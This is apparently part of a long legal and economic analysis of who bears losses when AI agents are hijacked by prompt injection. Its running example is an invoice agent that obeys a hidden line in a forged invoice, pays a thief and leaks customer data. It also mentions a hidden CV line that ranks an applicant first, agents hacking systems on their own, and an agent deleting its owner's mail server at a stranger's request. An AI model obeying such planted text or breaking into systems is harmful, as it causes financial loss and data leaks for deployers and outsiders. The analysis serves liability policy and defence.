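| $40,000 from the bookkeeping firm's account | No | The victim is a company |
| $2,000 from a consumer's account | Probably not | The loss is purely financial |
| A customer's data emailed to a stranger | Not by itself | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| A family's photographs deleted | Yes | The data were private |
| A firm's accounts deleted | No | The data were for work |
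| Burst pipes in a private home | Yes | The damage is to private property |
| Burst pipes in an office used only for work | No | The property was for work |

The consumer's claim for her $2,000 is the hardest to decide. She could argue that money is property and that the theft deprived her of it just as a fire would have. But the directive refers to property that is damaged or destroyed, and her money still exists in the thief's account. The preamble adds that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability. A court is therefore unlikely to accept her argument, even though theft is the most obvious use of a hijacked agent that can make payments.

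A sole trader is a natural person and so passes the first test, but the same objection would apply to stolen business money. Financial losses are recoverable when they result from damage on the list. For example, if burst pipes force a family into a hotel, the family can recover the hotel bill.

The customer whose data leaked is in a similar position. The preamble distinguishes a leak from the destruction of data and leaves leaks to data-protection law, so the GDPR remains his main route to compensation. He might also claim under the directive for psychological harm if he could prove that the leak caused a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

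National parliaments can't fill these gaps by, for example, adding stolen money to the list, because the directive generally forbids governments to give claimants more or less protection than it provides. Claimants can still sue in contract or negligence under each country's own law. A government that missed the December deadline would create a further gap, because victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed.

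The directive therefore puts pressure on vendors whose agents can delete family files or control equipment in people's homes, but very little on vendors whose agents process invoices.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most commercial software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design products to limit the ways attackers can get in, ship them with secure default settings, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. National authorities can order corrections or withdrawals and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so they would not repay the bookkeeping firm's $40,000 loss.

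Whether the act covers the invoice agent depends on how the vendor delivers it. An agent the firm installs is a product with digital elements, and the act also covers the vendor's servers if the product needs them to work. The act probably doesn't cover an agent the firm uses only through a website, although the Product Liability Directive would still treat it as a product.

The requirement that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market fits agents awkwardly. Every current model sometimes follows instructions planted in text it reads, and this weakness is well known, so a literal reading would keep all agents off the European market. Because the requirement depends on the maker's own assessment of the product's risks, regulators could take a more sensible approach and accept that the model will sometimes fail, but require the vendor to limit the consequences,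 for instance with a list of approved accounts.

The duty to report took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of active exploitation of a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. It must also tell the affected users. Exploitation means that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission, so a theft through a poisoned invoice would plausibly trigger the duty, but a demonstration such as EchoLeak would not.

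These reports could supply some of the missing figures on real hijackings, but a vendor can't report an attack that its customer mistook for an ordinary forged invoice. The act's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems to include a model's tendency to obey planted text, though vendors may dispute it.

A breach of the security rules can also help an injured person win damages indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A family that lost its photographs could invoke this presumption by showing a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act.

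### Article 15 and its postponement

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a direct legal duty to resist prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not paying invoices. If an applicant hid a line in his CV telling an employer's agent to rank him first, Article 15 would require the system's provider to have taken appropriate measures against this. If the provider had failed to do so, the authorities could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a better candidate who lost the job could not claim damages under the article itself.

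The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A provider of a high-risk system also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can generally satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting that act's standards.

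### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, alongside its revision of product liability, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have suited the bookkeeping firm better. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates, and companies could have used it as well as individuals.

Its main device was a presumption of causation. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care and that an AI system's output had caused the loss, the court would sometimes have presumed that the breach led to the output. For systems that are not high-risk, such as the invoice agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought this link excessively difficult to prove. Claimants could also have obtained evidence from companies, but only about high-risk systems.

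Even this law would not have guaranteed the firm any money, because it left each country to decide which losses could be compensated. French law can in principle allow damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but German negligence law usually does not. The firm would also have had to identify a duty that the vendor had broken.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Europe's detailed new rules cover the losses that hijacked agents are least likely to cause. Stolen money and business losses still fall under 27 national systems of contract and negligence law.

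### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316 is the California law that LASST relies on in its suit against OpenAI. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It does not make anyone liable, so the claimant still has to prove every part of an existing claim, such as negligence. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, is wrong to give a start date of January 2027 and to describe the law as making the deploying firm liable.

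AB 316 also expressly preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The vendor of the hijacked invoice agent would use those arguments rather than claim that the agent paid the thief of its own accord. It would blame the thief for writing the hidden line and the firm for letting the agent pay unknown accounts.

AB 316 does stop the vendor from admitting that its product was badly designed and then escaping liability by arguing that the model itself made the final decision to obey the line. The bookkeeping firm, which "used" the AI, can't make that argument either if its customer sues over the leaked data. But courts were already reluctant to accept such arguments, as Air Canada found in the case over its chatbot, so the statute probably changes few outcomes. It matters more in cases such as the suit over the Hugging Face break-in,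 where there was no hijacker and the defendant therefore can't blame an outside criminal.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced a bill to hold companies responsible for AI agents that hack. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three parts of the bill.

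- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

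The bill responds to agents that broke into systems without any outsider's encouragement, so it may not cover hijacked agents. Judging by the published descriptions, coverage depends on what the hijacker makes the agent do.

The bill probably does not cover the $40,000 payment, because the firm had given the agent the power to pay and the agent did not break into anything. It probably does not cover the leak of customer data either. The agent had permission to open those records, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing information one is allowed to obtain does not exceed authorised access under the CFAA. The thief may have committed an offence in either case, but the bill is aimed at developers and operators.

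The bill fits the earlier example of a hijacked agent that enters a supplier's private portal and copies its price list much better. The agent would be doing the hacking, regardless of who prompted it. Nothing in MeriTalk's account limits a developer's liability to agents that act on their own initiative, and "reasonable safeguards" would naturally include protection against hijacking. A developer could argue that Congress meant rogue agents, and that the hijacker committed the crime. Wording in the bill about manipulation by outsiders would settle the question.

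Accounts of the bill also differ on the mental state it requires, which could decide most cases. In a newspaper article before the announcement, Hawley wrote that companies would be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion". According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The later description also includes companies that had reason to know their agents were capable of crime.

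Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas a company can have reason to know of a risk it has never thought about. If the vendor of the invoice agent never considered that the agent could be used to attack a supplier's portal, that ignorance would help the vendor under a recklessness standard. It might not help under the broader "reason to know" standard, because by 2026 any vendor could have read about hijacked agents. A developer that tests its own models for hacking ability would find it hard to deny knowledge under either standard.

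The rule for operators could apply to the bookkeeping firm itself. The firm knowingly runs the agent, so the dispute would be about recklessness. Software has no state of mind in the ordinary legal sense, so a court would presumably ask whether the operator was reckless. A firm that had never heard of prompt injection probably was not, but one that had read a specific warning and then switched off the agent's confirmations would be more likely to be found reckless.

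"Reasonable safeguards" would be the developer's main protection from liability, but the descriptions of the bill don't define them. Courts might look to industry practice, which is unsettled, or weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. A bill that named a few safeguards, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach, would make the requirements clearer for small vendors, though the list would soon be outdated.

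The bill would also conflict with the contracts that shift liability to customers, as Dickinson Wright notes. A developer might recover a civil judgment from its customer through an indemnity, but no contract can transfer an executive's prison sentence. Murphy says the bill could send the heads of big AI companies to prison, so its criminal penalties may affect them more than its damages.

### Objections to the Hawley-Murphy bill

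Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not look to the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for these incidents. He is unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Under the department's own guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. A developer may not know that a hijacked agent is copying someone else's data.

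Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replies that there have been several such incidents, and only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. He has a point about the general danger, but knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing about a particular intrusion. The bill would make that difference matter less by holding developers liable for missing safeguards, which they control.

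Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal and technology experts at an October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also expected difficulty with open models that several parties have modified. If the invoice agent ran on such a model, the company that first released it, the one that retrained it and the vendor could each say that someone else was responsible for a safeguard.

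RedState's opinion article *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects to the bill on principle, arguing that only the people who commit an intrusion should be liable for it. It compares the bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers used its car to get away. The comparison fails for escaped agents, because no person is directing them. It fits hijacked agents somewhat better, because an attacker is directing them. But a hijacked agent is more like a car that a stranger can steer while its owner is inside, and people would expect the carmaker to address that.

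RedState also fears that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that several Republicans made similar arguments at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. Hawley predicts that liability would simply make companies pay more attention to how they develop and train their agents. Neither side offered figures. How much liability slowed development would depend in good part on which safeguards courts considered reasonable. A rule that required spending limits would slow it far less than one that required a model nobody could hijack.

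The bill's prospects are poor for now. Targeted News Service carried Hawley's release under a headline saying that the senators had "announced" the bill, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if it passed. RedState doubted that any such proposal would get far so late in this Congress. If the bill has not become law when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

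### Other bills in Congress

An older bill would do more to address the contracts that limit what victims recover. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. A claimant alleging defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, and could easily propose a list of approved accounts.

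The bill would also make unenforceable any term in a user agreement that waives rights or unreasonably restricts liability. If that applied to the invoice agent's vendor, a firm that a jury found 40% at fault would recover $24,000 instead of the $1,200 its contract allows. But according to Mondaq, the right to sue would belong to individuals and to state and federal attorneys general, so the firm might not be able to use it, though the firm's customer could. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law if the suit was filed afterwards, which may be unfair to companies that priced their products under the old rules.

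Deployers would be liable mainly for substantially changing a product without the developer's authority or for deliberately misusing it. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer was also liable in its own right. The bookkeeping firm could seek dismissal from its customer's claim over the leaked data, but would probably fail because it had given an invoice agent access to records the agent did not need.

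Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that in October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes the act as draft legislation. Such a law could help the customer with one of his hardest problems, that he has never dealt with the developer. It would do less for the firm, which has a contract with the vendor and lost only money.

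Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar name to the Hawley-Murphy bill but a different purpose. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 and cited the attack on Hugging Face in support. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that the draft he released in June was meant to protect consumer choice and fair competition among agents. More competition would help the bookkeeping firm choose a safer agent only if the firm could tell which agents were safer.

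## Who ought to bear the loss

Under existing law and contracts, the bookkeeping firm bears most of its $40,000 loss, and the customer may get nothing for his leaked data. Whether that is right depends on the purpose of the rules. A rule that makes wrongdoers pay and a rule that prevents thefts at the lowest cost would often, but not always, place the loss on the same party.

### Causing a loss, deserving blame and having to pay

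A person is causally responsible for a loss if it would not have happened without something they did. By that test, nearly everyone in the bookkeeping case is responsible. The thief wrote the hidden line, the office manager ordered the payments, the firm gave the agent access to its money, the vendor built a tool that pays any account, and the developer trained a model that followed the line. Moral responsibility is narrower, because the person must have done wrong, deliberately or through carelessness. Legal responsibility is a duty to pay, which a legislature can place on someone who did nothing wrong. Employers, for example, often have to compensate injured workers whether or not the employer caused the accident.

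*Agents of Chaos* describes a test in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server because someone else asked it to. The paper lists five parties who might be to blame, without choosing among them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted access, and the model's developer. It notes that psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers ask how they should, and the law has to decide who is responsible and attach consequences.

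An AI agent has no money, so someone else must bear any share of the loss that a jury assigns to it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied this with mock jurors, who divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system, then divided it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors initially gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the company absorbed the AI's whole share, it would bear 55%. If the jurors instead divided that share among the other three in proportion to their original shares, the company would bear only about 47%, and the user's share would rise to about 41%. On a $100,000 loss, this shift of blame away from the company ("blame leakage" in the paper) would save it about $8,000.

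### Only the attacker is to blame

The thief was the only person who meant to steal. On this view, the people he deceived do not share his guilt, and nobody should have to pay for another person's crime.

Being deceived does not excuse carelessness, however. A warehouse that leaves its customers' goods behind an unlocked door wrongs those customers, even if the burglar wrongs them more. The burglar has also probably disappeared, so a rule that only he should pay leaves the loss wherever it fell. A defender of this rule could reply that making someone else pay needs a justification, whereas leaving a loss where it fell does not. That reply is reasonable when the loss falls on the firm, which chose to use an agent, but much less so when it falls on the customer, who would be paying for a choice that other people made for their own benefit.

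### The deployer chose the permissions

The argument for making the firm bear the loss is that whoever controls a risk and profits from it should pay when it goes wrong, and the firm both decided what the agent could do and gains from the agent's work.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, which models systems of independent parts. Its basic rule is that no part can promise anything on another's behalf. Burgess's Downstream Principle places responsibility on whoever receives a service, because they can refuse it or look elsewhere. The model need not answer a prompt, the agent software need not act on the answer, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

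The principle is weakest in its premise that the recipient can refuse. The office manager could have refused to use an agent at all, but she could not refuse a hidden line or a payment call that she never saw. Burgess also accepts that negligent policies for offering or accepting a service can shift the blame. That exception could easily cover a vendor whose payment tool has no limits, so the principle is less decisive than it first appears.

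*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests treating the user as the agent's "keeper", under a new law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not careless. The paper concedes that foreseeability would probably matter in practice, because a user whose agent had never misbehaved would not know it was dangerous. Prompt injection is easier to foresee than the sporadic misbehaviour the paper discusses, but vendors know far more about it than an office manager does. If liability depends on knowledge of the danger, there is a stronger case for holding the vendor liable than the firm using the agent.

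### The vendor and developer knew of the weakness

The argument for making the vendor or developer pay is that both knew models follow planted instructions, either can make a change that protects every customer, and both can spread the cost of the remaining thefts through their prices. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* traces the point about prices to *Escola* (1944), in which Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and have the cost "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business".

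Suppose each of a vendor's 1,000 customers has a 1% yearly chance of losing $40,000. The vendor could reimburse every loss by adding about $400 a year to each customer's $1,200 bill. A firm that could not survive a $40,000 loss might be willing to pay that.

But careful firms would then be paying for careless ones, and a price rise of a third would drive some customers away. The vendor also doesn't know which suppliers are genuine. And it isn't wrong in itself to know about a weakness that nobody can remove, if the customers have been told. The best reply to this last objection is that the vendor could have limited the damage without fixing the model, for instance by letting the agent pay only approved accounts. That reply is weaker against the developer, but only the developer can make the model harder to hijack.

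### Everyone shares the responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, because no single party controls every layer of an agent. Developers should defend their models against injection and anticipate how customers will use them. Deployers should restrict access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users should grant permissions carefully, with help understanding the risks.

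Critics may answer that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves nobody accountable. Because the Forum's list leaves open who pays for a theft, each party can blame another for not doing its job. The Forum's members, as developers, would also benefit from a standard that leaves so much to their customers.

This is a strong objection to leaving the shares vague, but a law could avoid that by letting the victim recover everything from any party at fault and leaving those parties to divide the bill. There is also an economic reason to share the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several parties can reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to reduce it. It finds that current rules expose the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error, and that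 no country has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, changed how economists think about accidents. According to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of his work, the only economic question people asked about accidents before the 1960s was how best to compensate victims. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply.

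In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this idea into a test for strict, or no-fault, liability. A court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court would not have to make the comparison itself, which is an advantage in cases involving hijacked agents because nobody has good figures for how often attacks happen.

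In the bookkeeping case, the vendor looks like the least-cost avoider. It can build a list of approved accounts once and spread the cost over all its customers, while each firm would have to confirm payments one by one. But Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea depends on either party being able to prevent the accident alone. The vendor's list doesn't help if the office manager never fills it in. The invented figures below illustrate the problem, in amounts per firm per year.

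| Precautions | Cost to vendor | Cost to firm | Chance of a $40,000 theft | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 2% | $800 | $800 |
| Firm confirms each new account | $0 | $450 | 0.4% | $160 | $610 |
| Vendor builds a list, firm ignores it | $50 | $0 | 2% | $800 | $850 |
| Vendor builds a list, firm maintains it | $50 | $60 | 0.1% | $40 | $150 |

The cheapest result requires work from both the vendor and the firm. If the vendor must refund every theft, the firm has no financial reason to spend $60 maintaining the list. If the firm bears every theft, the vendor has no reason to spend $50 building the list unless customers will pay for it, and customers who cannot judge security may not pay for it.

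Shavell shows that either of two rules can solve this. Under the first, the vendor is strictly liable unless the firm was careless, so the firm maintains the list to keep its right to a refund. Under the second, the vendor is liable only if it was careless, so it builds the list to escape liability, and the firm maintains the list because it bears the remaining losses. Both rules lead to the $150 result if courts know what care to expect from each side. When a developer is also involved, courts need to know what care to expect from three parties whose precautions affect one another. For example, extra training of the model prevents less harm if the payment tool has good limits.

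### Negligence and strict liability compared

Shavell's basic model has one party that can reduce the risk. It spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and the harm is *h*. The best amount of care, *x*\*, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, the party pays both terms, so it chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, a party that spends *x*\* owes nothing more. If it spends less, its cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is at least *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h* and therefore more than *x*\*. So it chooses *x*\* again. Both rules produce the same level of care if courts set the right standard and can see whether the party met it.

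Courts can check whether a payment tool has a list of approved accounts, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a developer trained its model against enough attacks. Negligence gives developers little reason to take precautions that courts can't assess, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to take any precaution that prevents losses. This favours strict liability where preventing losses depends on a developer's internal work, such as training.

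The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose a vendor could let its invoice agent read customer records, which would be worth $100 a year to each firm. Reasonable precautions would cost $50, and the remaining risk would cost the firm's customers $80. The feature would cost more than it is worth, because the total cost is $130. Under negligence, the vendor would add the feature anyway because it would pay only the $50. Under strict liability, it would also pay the $80, so it would leave the feature out.

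Strict liability has the opposite weakness when victims also choose how much risk to take. If the vendor refunds every theft from a careful firm, the firm may let the agent handle more payments than it should. Shavell proves that no rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to take the right care and engage in the right amount of activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. Strict liability suits a customer whose data leaks, because he did not choose to use an agent. The case is less clear when the firm loses its own money, because the firm decides how many payments to entrust to the agent. But if the firm underestimates the risk, strict liability also helps by including the expected cost of thefts in the vendor's price.

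Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) leaves fairness, risk-bearing and the cost of lawsuits out of the comparison. The cost of lawsuits alone could change the answer. His 2005 survey cites estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives, so moving $40,000 from one company to another could cost another $40,000.

### Vendors too poor to pay

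Liability deters a company only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such a defendant takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity.

Suppose a forged invoice could cost a vendor's customers $4 million, and a $50,000 precaution would cut the yearly chance of that loss from 5% to 2%. The precaution prevents $120,000 of expected loss a year, so the vendor should take it. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the fact that money spent on the precaution is no longer available to pay victims.

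- Under strict liability, the precaution saves the vendor 3% of its assets on average, so it pays only if the vendor owns more than about $1.67 million.
- Under negligence, it removes the vendor's liability altogether and saves 5% of its assets, so it pays above $1 million.
- A vendor with $500,000 would skip the precaution under either rule.

This matches Shavell's finding that the problem is less severe under negligence. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite when care costs money instead of effort, as a vendor's precautions usually do, so lawmakers should not choose between the rules on this basis. Neither rule is enough for the smallest vendors, and many invoice agents may come from them.

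### Four versions of the theft

The answers are easiest to compare by slightly changing the facts of the $40,000 theft. In the table, strict liability makes the vendor bear the loss unless the firm was careless.

| Approach | Firm switched off a confirmation step | Vendor left the step off by default | Manager approved a misleading prompt | Every known precaution failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker is to blame | Thief | Thief | Thief | Thief |
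| Deployer chose the permissions | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Vendor or developer knew | Firm, if clearly warned | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor or developer |
| Shared responsibility | Mostly firm | Mostly vendor | Mostly vendor | No obvious shares |
| Least-cost avoider | Firm | Vendor | Vendor | Nobody at present |
| Negligence | Firm | Vendor, if the step was worth its cost | Vendor | Nobody, so the firm bears it |
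| Strict liability | Firm | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |

When the firm switched the step off, it removed a protection it could easily have kept. Zhang and Xu divide responsibility among the agent's provider, the platform and the account holder, and they hold the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. "Knowingly" is an important limit. If the product asked for approval so often that most customers turned the requests off, the vendor should share the loss, because it could have predicted this and designed fewer, better requests.

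A vendor that left the confirmation step off by default could have protected every customer by changing one setting. That makes the vendor the least-cost avoider, but does not prove it was negligent. On the earlier figures, confirming every new account was not worth the cost if the yearly chance of theft was only 1%. Requiring confirmation only for large payments would have cost less, and the case against the vendor is strongest if it did not make even that the default. Under the deployer theory, the firm still bears the loss because it could have changed the setting, but this is unconvincing if the firm never knew the setting existed.

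In the version with the misleading prompt, the manager clicked "approve" on a box that named her regular supplier but not the account number. She took the last step before the money left, so she would be to blame under a rule that holds the last human decision-maker responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers a better approach. It proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care people took, and map how each party's choices contributed to the harm before dividing the blame. Here, that would trace the harm to whoever designed the box. If the box had displayed the new account number with a clear warning, most of the blame would move to the firm.

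The approaches differ most when everyone took every known precaution and the attack still succeeded. Nobody was careless, so a negligence rule leaves the loss with the victim. Nobody could have prevented the loss cheaply either, so the least-cost avoider test doesn't immediately identify who should bear it, although over several years the developer may be best able to find a new defence. Strict liability gives the vendor a reason to look for that defence or press its developer to find one, and the vendor's price then reflects the remaining risk. If the victim is the firm that deployed the agent, a lawmaker could reasonably leave the loss there or move it to the vendor. Leaving the loss with the firm's customer is hard to defend, because the customer took no part in the decision to use the agent and got none of the benefit.

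### Strict liability with limits

A law could make vendors strictly liable to outsiders while letting negligence or contract govern losses to the firms that buy their agents. This would protect outsiders without making the vendor insure every payment a firm chooses to automate. The firm would also have to be liable to outsiders, so that they could still be compensated if the vendor is insolvent.

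*The Agent Economy* (2026) calls full liability for an agent's creator or operator "sponsor liability", and objects that sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to limit what they might owe. Tight control is partly a benefit if an agent can be hijacked, but it also prevents the agent from doing some useful work.

Liability could also depend on how much authority the deployer gave the agent. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law treated the business dealings of enslaved people. A master owed the full amount of a deal he had ordered. For other dealings connected with the *peculium*, a fund he had entrusted to an enslaved person, he owed only up to the fund's value. A modern version might make a deployer liable to outsiders for unauthorised purchases only up to the agent's spending limit. Shops could check the limit before accepting an order, and deployers would have a reason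 to keep it low. The scheme would not work for leaked data, because a spending limit does not cap the harm a leak can do.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken a stated set of precautions. For an invoice agent, these might be a list of approved accounts that the agent can't edit, a limit on total payments, and confirmation prompts that show the account number.

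The main benefit of a safe harbour is certainty. Shavell shows that companies tend to take too much care when they cannot predict how a court will judge them. A small vendor may also stay out of the market. With a clear list of precautions, it would know what to build. But once a vendor has done everything on the list, it gains nothing from going further, and attackers will study the same list. A safe harbour would also leave the loss with the victim when every known precaution failed, as negligence does.

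Zhang and Xu's certification scheme works in a similar way. An agent that meets requirements on authorisation, auditing, data use and security gets a protected right to operate a user's account, while a platform can still refuse one that does not. Certification gives the agent access to the platform but does not shield anyone from paying for harm. That separation is worth copying, so that a vendor could earn easier access to banks and websites by meeting a standard but remain liable to outsiders if its agent hurts them. If a legislature offers protection from liability, it should make the protection expire unless the product keeps passing tests by adaptive attackers.

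### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of vendors too poor to pay damages. These vendors have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. If a vendor with $500,000 in assets faces a possible $4 million liability, seven-eighths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would otherwise escape through insolvency.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Insurers can easily check a list of approved accounts, but would struggle to check how carefully a vendor reviews its software each week. Compulsory insurance can also keep companies with few assets out of the market, even when their products would do more good than harm. Because one forgery could hit thousands of insured firms at once, the state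 might have to cap or share the largest losses.

*The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could eventually post cryptocurrency as collateral for the harm they do. Collateral is quick to collect, but it ties up a lot of money. To guarantee a $40,000 refund to each of 1,000 firms, a vendor would have to lock away $40 million, although it might expect to pay out only $400,000 a year. The paper recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually towards insurance and collateral.

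### Mandatory incident reporting

A duty to report hijackings would not compensate anyone, but it would make the other proposals work better. Insurers could use the reports to set premiums, courts to judge which attacks were foreseeable, and legislatures to update a safe harbour when its precautions stop working. The EU's new reporting duty for software makers is a start, but it only works if the maker learns of the attack. A useful report would record what the agent read, what it did, which safeguards were on, what the loss was and who paid it.

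Companies may hesitate to investigate incidents if their reports can be used as evidence against them. A legislature could keep the reports out of court while leaving victims free to obtain the underlying logs, much as aviation rules in many countries separate safety investigations from lawsuits. Deployers would also need to meet a simple requirement, such as keeping the agent's logs and the original message for a year after a disputed payment. Without those records, nobody may be able to tell a hijacking from an ordinary forged invoice.
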